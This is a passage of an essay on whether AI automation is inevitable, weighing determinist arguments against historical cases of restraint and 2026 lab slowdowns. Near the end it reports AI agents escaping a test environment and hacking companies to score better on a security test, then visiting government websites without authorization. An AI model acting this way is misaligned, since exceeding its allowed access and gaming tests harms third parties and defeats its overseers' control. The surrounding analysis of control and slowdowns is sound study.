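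This helps Barnett and colleagues' case, because AI that could do any job would be a very big idea and many companies are already pursuing it. If one gave up, a rival would probably get there fairly soon. But Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries that wanted cheap aluminum, and nobody was trying to stop either man. Simultaneous invention suggests that a single inventor can rarely prevent a technology, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if whole societies tried.

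The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in an earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*. He conceded its main difficulty, which is that to show convincingly that an invention was inevitable, one would have to rerun history and see whether it reappeared.

Isolated civilizations are the closest we have to running history twice. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, money, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Some of the similarities between them are less independent than they look, because the Spanish had borrowed from other societies. They learned to use zero, for example, from the Arab world, which had learned it from India. But Europe and Asia had no part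 in what the Aztecs built.

The same comparison is evidence against the idea that technologies develop in a fixed order. The Aztecs ran a large empire without iron tools or wheeled transport, both of which Europeans had used for over 2,000 years. The timing also varied. People in Mesopotamia could write by about 3200 BC, roughly two thousand years, at least, before anyone in Mexico. A tendency that allows gaps that long is no reason to think people couldn't postpone a technology for fifty years.

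In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives more weight to the absence of wheeled transport. Drago doubts that a lack of animals to pull carts explains it, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never harnessed them to carts. The Maya also built a raised stone road more than sixty miles long. Drago says that replying that carts would have arrived eventually makes the claim impossible to refute, since no absence ever lasts long enough to count against it.

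In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position in between. New technologies mostly combine older ones, so the number of possible technologies is enormous. People explore these possibilities haphazardly, and technologies that get an early lead attract more work, which extends their lead. Clancy concludes that history strongly influences the timing, order and details of technologies. But perhaps only a small share of the possibilities are useful, and people can discover the same facts about nature by many routes, so he suspects that the major technologies would appear sooner or later. If he is right, Barnett and colleagues are correct that much the same technologies would appear, but wrong that they would appear in the same order or take the same form.

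Barnett and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail only when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They accept that people can restrain a technology when it has good substitutes or when its benefits come slowly. Drago objects that any technology people manage to restrain can then be dismissed as not important enough. The objection is fair unless somebody estimates the advantage beforehand, in which case the narrower claim is close to Dafoe's theory and much more plausible than the stream metaphor.

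### Do tools have to lose?

The founders' case about AI depends less on history than on a comparison between two ways of cleaning a room. A company can give a cleaner a better tool, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, but every room still needs a person in it. Or it can build robots that do the whole job and send a thousand of them to a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mainly assist workers while its abilities are limited, but they think full automation will be far more competitive in the long run in virtually every job.

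The comparison makes full automation look better than it is, because it sets a perfect robot against a fairly primitive tool. Suppose a person takes an hour to clean a room and earns $20 an hour. A machine that leaves the person only three minutes of work cuts the labor cost from $20 a room to $1. Removing the person saves only that last dollar. If a robot that never needs help costs $2 a room more than one that sometimes does, the company will keep the cleaner. A tool can therefore remain competitive as long as the hardest few minutes of a job are expensive to automate.

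One cleaner could now do the work of 20, so unless people wanted far more cleaning, most cleaners would still lose their jobs, even if the technology is called a tool. But the few who remained could stop the work or refuse an instruction, so the difference between nearly full and full automation may matter more for control than for employment.

Drago thinks tools could do better than this. Drago expects people who fear replacement to pay for AI that helps them compete, and they outnumber the companies that want to replace them. The makers of such tools could therefore learn faster and bring their costs down, as the makers of solar panels did. Drago suggests building AI systems that are tailored to one person's skills and act only for that person, models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

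When Drago wrote this in 2025, AI that assisted people was clearly more useful than AI agents working alone. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this part of the case is weaker now. Drago also concedes that the market for these tools would shrink if too many customers lost their incomes first. (Both sides have something to sell. Drago co-founded a company that is developing personal AI of this kind, and the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.)

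### The same pressure, different conclusions

Jan Kulveit also replied to the Mechanize essay. He rejects what he calls "complete technological determinism" because it denies that people can act together on a large scale or might get better at doing so. He admits that humanity doesn't coordinate well now. In his view, some people are building AI and other tools that would help humanity coordinate, others are trying to make human labor worthless as fast as possible, and the future depends on who succeeds first.

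Both sides expect much the same competitive pressure to adopt AI. Barnett and colleagues write that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to replace humans will eventually lose their place to people who don't. The two sides disagree about whether an agreement among the competitors could relieve this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues hope it could, which is reasonable in principle, but coordination would have to improve within the next few years or decades, and the habits and institutions that support it have usually taken much longer to develop.

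They also disagree about whether the result would be good. Barnett and colleagues spend most of their essay arguing that full automation is inevitable and only a short section arguing that it is desirable. They expect material abundance, cures that greatly lengthen life, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

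These views are consistent because Barnett expects people to live on investments, welfare and other income besides wages. In another essay that Drago quotes, Mechanize argues that the benefits will be widely shared, since rich people would already have abolished redistribution if they had the power to. But rich people have lacked that power in societies that needed everyone else's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about implicit alignment, full automation would remove one of the main reasons redistribution has survived.

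Part of the disagreement is about values. Barnett has said he would object if AI systems seized power by force, but that it would probably be good, or at least morally neutral, if people willingly gave them power through trade and law. Kulveit and colleagues describe humans losing power in a way that would break few laws, and they consider it a catastrophe.

A determinist can also share their fears, because determinism by itself is no reason to welcome full automation. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, is by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks that how people produce things shapes their society. Growing rice, for instance, requires neighbors to share irrigation, while a family can grow wheat more or less on its own. By the same reasoning, a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well.

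### Five weaknesses compared

Critics have found five recurring weaknesses in determinist arguments. These weaknesses apply very unevenly to Cohen, the founders of Mechanize and the argument about gradual disempowerment.

| Weakness | Cohen | Barnett and colleagues | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | Partly exposed: explains why people want growth, but not how they change who owns what | Exposed on past inventions, much less on AI | Hardly exposed, though they don't measure how strong the pressure is |
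| A single path | Exposed on forms of ownership, not on machines | Fully exposed | Partly exposed: several routes, but nearly all lead to the same place |
| Competition taken as given | Exposed only if competition is his mechanism | Fully exposed | Partly exposed: they think countries could agree to limit it |
| Conflict left out | Not exposed, but too confident about who wins | Fully exposed | Partly exposed |
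| Predictions that help to fulfil themselves | Slightly exposed | Fully exposed | Slightly exposed |

### Mechanisms and interests

Cohen illustrated his mechanism with what he called a "somewhat naive story", which Jacobin quotes at length. The members of a poor society live as equals and want to be better off. One of them suggests putting treadmills on the riverbank to push more water onto the fields. A trial goes well, but nobody volunteers for the work, so they choose the treaders by lot. The work is so unpleasant that the treaders need strict supervision, and many people apply to be supervisors. The society of equals becomes one of supervisors, farmers and treaders because that arrangement makes the better technology workable.

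At each step people choose something because they expect it to make them better off. The treaders do badly, but only after everyone has agreed to a lottery that anyone might lose. If the treadmills had made the whole society miserable, people would have had good reason to take them down. Cohen's mechanism depends on people acting in their own interests, so it gives some grounds for expecting technical progress to serve those interests, at least in the long run.

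Suppose that two villages compete for the same land, and that both would rather have smaller harvests and no treaders. If one village builds treadmills anyway, its population will grow and it may eventually take the other's fields, so the second village has to build them too. The people in Cohen's story adopt treadmills because they prefer life with them, but these villagers adopt them because a village without treadmills could lose its land to one that has them.

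Selection can therefore supply a pressure that Cohen's theory lacks, but it also removes his reason for optimism. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 article by MacInnes and others, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Human interests still affect the outcome, since each village acts to protect itself and the two could agree to do without treadmills. They would affect it less if AI systems made the villages' decisions.

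Barnett and colleagues argue that competition prevents anyone from refusing full automation, as in the story of the two villages. They also argue that people should be glad of it, which is closer to Cohen's story, in which people accept a technology for its benefits. But the fact that people can't refuse a technology is not evidence that it is good for them.

### One path or several

Cohen's four stages allow many kinds of machine but only one sequence of economic structures. People who believe only one outcome is possible have little reason to compare alternatives, and Cohen later came to see a danger in this kind of thinking. He thought Marxists had neglected the work of designing a socialist society because Marx and Engels had written as if a single new society were growing in the womb of the old one.

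Kulveit and colleagues allow for more than one outcome, from a comfortable loss of influence to destitution. They think people can still intervene, and they say nobody yet has an attractive and detailed picture of how humans could keep their influence alongside very capable AI. Cohen noticed the same gap in Marxism, but Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a problem for research.

Even when an outcome is inevitable, people can still make important choices about how it happens. *Water Above the Ocean* compares how British colonies became independent. Britain would probably have lost them all eventually, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. If full automation is coming, it may still matter enormously whether it takes five years or fifty, and who controls it in the meantime. Barnett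 and colleagues assume that sooner is better, but they don't consider what people could do with the extra time if it came later.

### Competition as a fixed condition

Brenner objects to taking market competition for granted, but none of Cohen's basic premises requires competition, so the objection affects Cohen only if he uses the market to explain how property relations arose. The objection applies more directly to Barnett and colleagues, who say that "hard physical constraints" and "unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the future. Physical constraints are the same for everyone, but taxes, subsidies and property law change economic incentives all the time.

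Public choices can change which technology competition favors, as they did with solar power. Drago points out that solar power couldn't compete with fossil fuels on cost until governments and investors had supported it for years. Once it became cheap, competition helped it spread.

Kulveit and colleagues take competition less for granted, treating it as a strong pressure that people could change. They propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, speeding up democratic procedures, and developing AI "delegates" to represent a person's interests. They warn that companies will try to evade any rule that costs them a lot of money, and that limits on AI will depend on international cooperation.

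Kulveit and colleagues' pessimism about such limits could still discourage people from trying. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper about information retrieval research (the study of search systems), criticizes computer scientists who assume that an AI future is inevitable and try only to moderate or delay its harms. That description fits some of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals, but not their search for ways to strengthen people's influence over institutions.

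### Conflict and its outcome

Levine and Wright observed that Western Marxists had come to accuse theorists like Cohen, almost automatically, of denying the importance of class struggle. The accusation was unfair to Cohen. If Levine and Wright are right about class capacities, his mistake was to assume that the class best able to develop production would generally win.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar assumption about the other side, expecting the people and institutions that use AI most to defeat those who resist it. They have a better reason than Cohen had, because they explain how AI would take away the resisters' means of fighting. But this explanation works best once automation is nearly complete, and the conflict is likely to begin long before then.

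Barnett and colleagues leave conflict out almost entirely. They write about what "humanity" will do, and mention resistance mainly to say that it fails. Noble would have asked who will own the thousand cleaning robots, who will set their pace, and whether the cleaners will have any say. The essay doesn't address these questions, although whether the cleaners would have reason to be glad depends largely on the answers.

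### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was sound to begin with. Robert Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Jedlička thinks beliefs about AI can work the same way. Investors who expect full automation will pay for it, and engineers who expect it will want to work on it. The prediction may then come true, but this wouldn't show that full automation had been unavoidable.

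Kulveit and colleagues describe one effect of people's expectations, when students stop training for work they expect AI to take over. So Jedlička is not quite right that they ignore such effects.

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize are much more open to the charge of technological determinism, because they use inevitability as a reason to take part. Drago calls this argument a recruiting tactic and compares them to Marx, who urged workers in the Communist Manifesto to make a revolution he considered certain. But Marx was not a fatalist, so it made sense for him to urge workers on. Similarly, Mechanize can consistently believe that full automation is coming and try to bring it sooner.

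A better objection is that "somebody else will do it" can be true of each person without being true of everyone together. One depositor who keeps their money in a failing bank will not save it, and one engineer who turns down a job will not stop full automation. But the bank fails because all the depositors reason this way. If most AI engineers, investors and governments decided they had a choice, the prediction might prove wrong.

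A prediction can also fail because people take it seriously and act to prevent it. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced insurance against sickness, accidents and old age, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Marx's forecast of revolution may have become less accurate because powerful people took the threat seriously. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a similar possibility with AI, in which people expect a great breakthrough and react strongly enough to redirect or prevent it.

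Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope that their warning will help prevent what it predicts in this way. But it could also help bring it about. A minister who reads that countries with human officials will fall behind may conclude that rival governments are already replacing theirs with AI, and decide to do the same before finding out whether they are.

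## Whether competitors can hold back a technology

Before copying imagined rivals, the minister could ask whether people who held back from a technology fell behind. Barnett and colleagues discuss several technologies that governments have restrained or tried to restrain. China's long monopoly on silk production is another case.

| Technology | Who went without it | For how long | What they gave up | Could they catch up? |
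|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The United States, which approved no new reactors | 1978 to 2012 | Cleaner air, but not much money | Yes, slowly and expensively |
| Nuclear weapons | All but nine states | Since 1968, when the main treaty opened | Possibly a great deal of security | Some could, within a few years |
| Human cloning | Everyone, as far as we know | Since 1997 | Unclear, and decades away | Yes, but clones take 20 years to grow up |
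| Strong encryption | Foreign customers of American software companies | Until 2000 | Privacy and security | Yes, almost at once |
| Textile machinery | Britain's rivals | 1774 to 1843 | Cheap yarn and cloth | Yes, within about 20 years |
| Silk production | The Mediterranean world | About 650 years | The profits of a luxury trade | Only with live silkworm eggs |

The United States could have built more reactors, and Sweden could probably have built a bomb, but neither did. With encryption, textile machinery and silk, a government kept using the technology at home while trying to keep it from others. Those three cases can show how long a leader can keep its rivals behind, but not whether people who abstain from a technology fall behind those who don't.

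### Reactors and clones

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because Americans could burn coal, oil or gas instead. This seems right, since France got about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors for decades without overtaking the United States. The greatest harm from burning coal was probably deaths from air pollution, but a country can suffer such deaths for a long time without becoming much weaker than its rivals.

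It is also unclear how much of this was restraint. American utilities were already canceling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The long gap did make it harder to start again. When utilities in Georgia built two new reactors, they had few experienced suppliers and workers, and the reactors opened about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost.

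Human cloning has been possible in principle since Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Barnett and colleagues say this is weak evidence that competitors can hold back a technology, because cloning would take many decades to give anyone a real competitive advantage. A government that cloned its best physicist today would wait about 25 years for any useful work, and at an interest rate of 7 percent, a dollar received in 25 years is worth about 18 cents now.

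But slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because governments fund primary schools, whose benefits take nearly as long to arrive. Cloning was also dangerous (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), and most people found the idea of cloning a child repugnant. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, even though China's government could have encouraged his work to get ahead of more cautious countries.

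Cloning therefore shows that restraint can last for a generation when the benefits are distant and few people want them. No country has gone ahead with it, so the case provides no evidence of what happens to a country that abstains while its rivals proceed.

### The bomb

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the true test of whether competitors can hold back a technology, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. They point out that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But far fewer did so than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than 60 years later only nine have them.

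Most of the others could not have built a bomb easily, but some could. Sweden began working towards one in the 1940s but gave up the idea in the 1960s, even though it was close to the Soviet Union and belonged to no military alliance. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Nobody conquered either country. Ukraine's case is more worrying. In the 1990s it sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, which invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, but a working arsenal of its own might well have deterred the invasion.

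Barnett and colleagues could say that countries like Germany and Japan have a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own, because they rely on American ones. That is true, but it makes their claim much weaker, because it means that people can create a substitute for even the most powerful weapon ever built by political agreement.

Abstaining was also less risky than it looks, because a country could change its mind later without necessarily falling behind for good. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, even though it was recovering from a devastating war.

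Agreement did less to change the behavior of countries that already had the bomb. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, partly because American and Soviet negotiators agreed on limits that satellites and inspectors could check. But only South Africa has given up weapons that it built itself. Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented the technology from being developed, but the history gives much less support to the idea that every capable country had to adopt it.

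### Keeping a technology from rivals

Britain banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774 and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Richard Arkwright had patented the original machine in 1769, so Americans were about 20 years behind. British machine makers eventually campaigned against the ban because they were losing orders to foreign firms, and Parliament repealed it in 1843.

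The American government had even less success with encryption, which it treated as a weapon under its export rules. In the mid-1990s, American companies could generally sell web browsers abroad only if the secret keys were 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student used more than a hundred computers to find one of these keys in eight days. The methods for stronger encryption were already in published research, so foreign programmers could write their own versions and take customers from American companies.

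Barnett and colleagues say that American efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. That fits the Clipper Chip, a design with a built-in way for the government to listen in, which officials announced in 1993 and had effectively given up by 1996. But the export limits lasted until 2000, and although they failed to stop strong encryption, they affected software long after they ended. Many programs kept the weak settings that companies had added for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using them.

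Silk-making stayed secret far longer. People around the Mediterranean were buying Chinese silk by about 100 BC, but they could not make their own until monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople around AD 552, according to the Byzantine historian Procopius. Making silk required live eggs, mulberry leaves and people who knew how to raise the worms, whereas anyone with a telephone line could copy an encryption program and a good mechanic could remember how a machine was built. Importing silk cost the Romans a lot of money, but the lack of silkworms did not weaken their army.

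AI is partly like encryption, because someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can copy the model for almost nothing. But training a new model takes a huge number of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and in that respect AI is like silk.

### What could refute the claim

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may delay or regulate a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, but not that they can forgo it. As Drago objected, it is hard to see what could refute this claim. Barnett and colleagues also do not say how many generations without human cloning would count against it.

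Testing the claim would require rating technologies beforehand by how much they offer, how soon they offer it, and how hard they are to replace. Suppose a technology rated highly on all three, and several countries that could have built it went without it for 30 years while their rivals used it. If those countries did not fall behind, the claim would be false. The closest case is Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, but historians have since found that Sweden secretly cooperated with NATO, so it may have had more protection than it admitted.

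The available examples are also a biased sample. Failed bans on famous technologies are easy to find. If people stop a technology early enough, it never becomes famous, so nobody counts it as an example of successful restraint.

Another difficulty is that new substitutes can be developed, as the history of solar power shows. A technology that nothing can replace today may have a substitute in 20 years if enough people look for one.

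So the claim is a sensible rule of thumb for close rivals, but the history does not show that it always holds. The claim also allows for delay, which is the aim of most proposals about AI in 2026.

### One company slowing down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a security test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

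OpenAI paused again in September after its agents visited government websites without authorization. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic followed on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how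 well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model builds a better one without human involvement.

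These decisions show that a leading company can slow down for some weeks and survive. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurt their competitive position, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026).

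Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped developing AI. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, and Anthropic is continuing its other research. The two companies also slowed down within a few months of each other, so neither had long to pull ahead of the other. And outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

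Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which competition rewards caution. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

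This selection pressure is real, and it works in the opposite direction from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. It depends on skilled researchers being scarce and caring about safety. As AI takes over more of the research, companies will need these researchers less and the pressure will weaken, just as a strike does when employers need the strikers less.

### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI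 far more capable than any human.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The delay in pretraining has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. The model that Anthropic starts training in January can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. But companies can keep using their previous model while they wait, and Gould and Bostock point out that the previous model is only slightly worse.

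All these figures come from one group's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of fastest progress. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes a start in January 2027 and coverage of every small improvement, which he calls generous.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing to do is stop the car. He supposes it may take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then delay reaching it by 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

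### Whether rivals can agree

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have now signed. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause.

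People inside the companies believe that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. They could be wrong about how hard it is, and the belief is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. By that logic, OpenAI would keep racing even if it knew that Anthropic would slow down.

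But an executive who seriously fears a catastrophe may prefer to slow down as long as everyone else does too. In that case the main obstacle is mistrust, and a reliable way of checking on rivals could remove it. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking would not be enough without some penalty for racing. The companies' public statements fit a problem of trust better, but companies can easily make such statements without meaning them.

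Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September Altman was telling employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI 2026). They proposed limiting how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities and letting companies relax the limits as safety methods improve. They also wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not be disadvantaged.

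The companies did not explain who would enforce these limits, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). It is also unclear what they would measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Inspectors could enforce arms limits by counting missiles, but AI companies do not yet have a comparable way to measure how intelligent their models are.

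Competitors that agree to hold back a technology may also face a legal problem, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is normally a cartel, which competition law exists to prevent. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers to jointly stop certain work whenever one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model, identified this as an obstacle.

In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter urging the companies to work together, because they thought coordinated efforts to slow down were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google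 made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety.

The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and public statements differ from a secret deal. But the case is a reminder that these companies compete partly because the law requires them to, and legislators could relax that requirement by changing a statute.

### What a government can change

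The US government has shown that it can stop a company quickly. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes both restrictions. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

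This is strong evidence that a state can control what its own companies sell, but weak evidence that it can slow AI down, because the suspension lasted less than three weeks and the order applied to finished models. Anthropic risked losing customers to its rivals during those weeks, so the order affected the company's position more than the wider AI race.

But if a rule makes every company wait 90 days, none loses its place to another. Amodei's proposed law would impose such a rule on American companies. It would also require outside testing and let the government block dangerous training.

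The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is much weaker because it is voluntary. On December 3, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. If the companies meet these deadlines, the accord will have shown that rivals can agree to inspection, though the deadlines do not require anyone to slow down.

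National rules also don't bind foreign competitors. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. American companies could probably accept that delay and stay ahead. But Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and no American lead is long enough for that. He therefore wants the United States to pause soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

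### Delay and form

A delay changes the form of a technology only if people use the time. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The company will extend the delay if its next model still falls short of its standards. If this work succeeds, the model that arrives in 2027 will be harder to steal and more likely to do what its developers intend, which may matter more than when it arrives.

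The waiting period is less certain to affect the form AI takes. Amodei wants to keep people involved in building AI, but a 90-day wait does not require anyone to do anything in that time. He also proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, which would do more to keep people involved. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

These measures mainly address AI that escapes control or helps someone commit a crime. They do little about gradual disempowerment, because a model that follows instructions can still replace an accountant if its release is delayed by six months. The Hollywood writers' contract gives workers some say in how employers use AI, but none of these measures does.

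OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence comes closest to addressing human disempowerment, because people are more likely to keep real authority over AI whose decisions they can still understand. But the limit would not prevent job losses, since even a model no more capable than a good accountant would put accountants out of work if it cost a dollar an hour.
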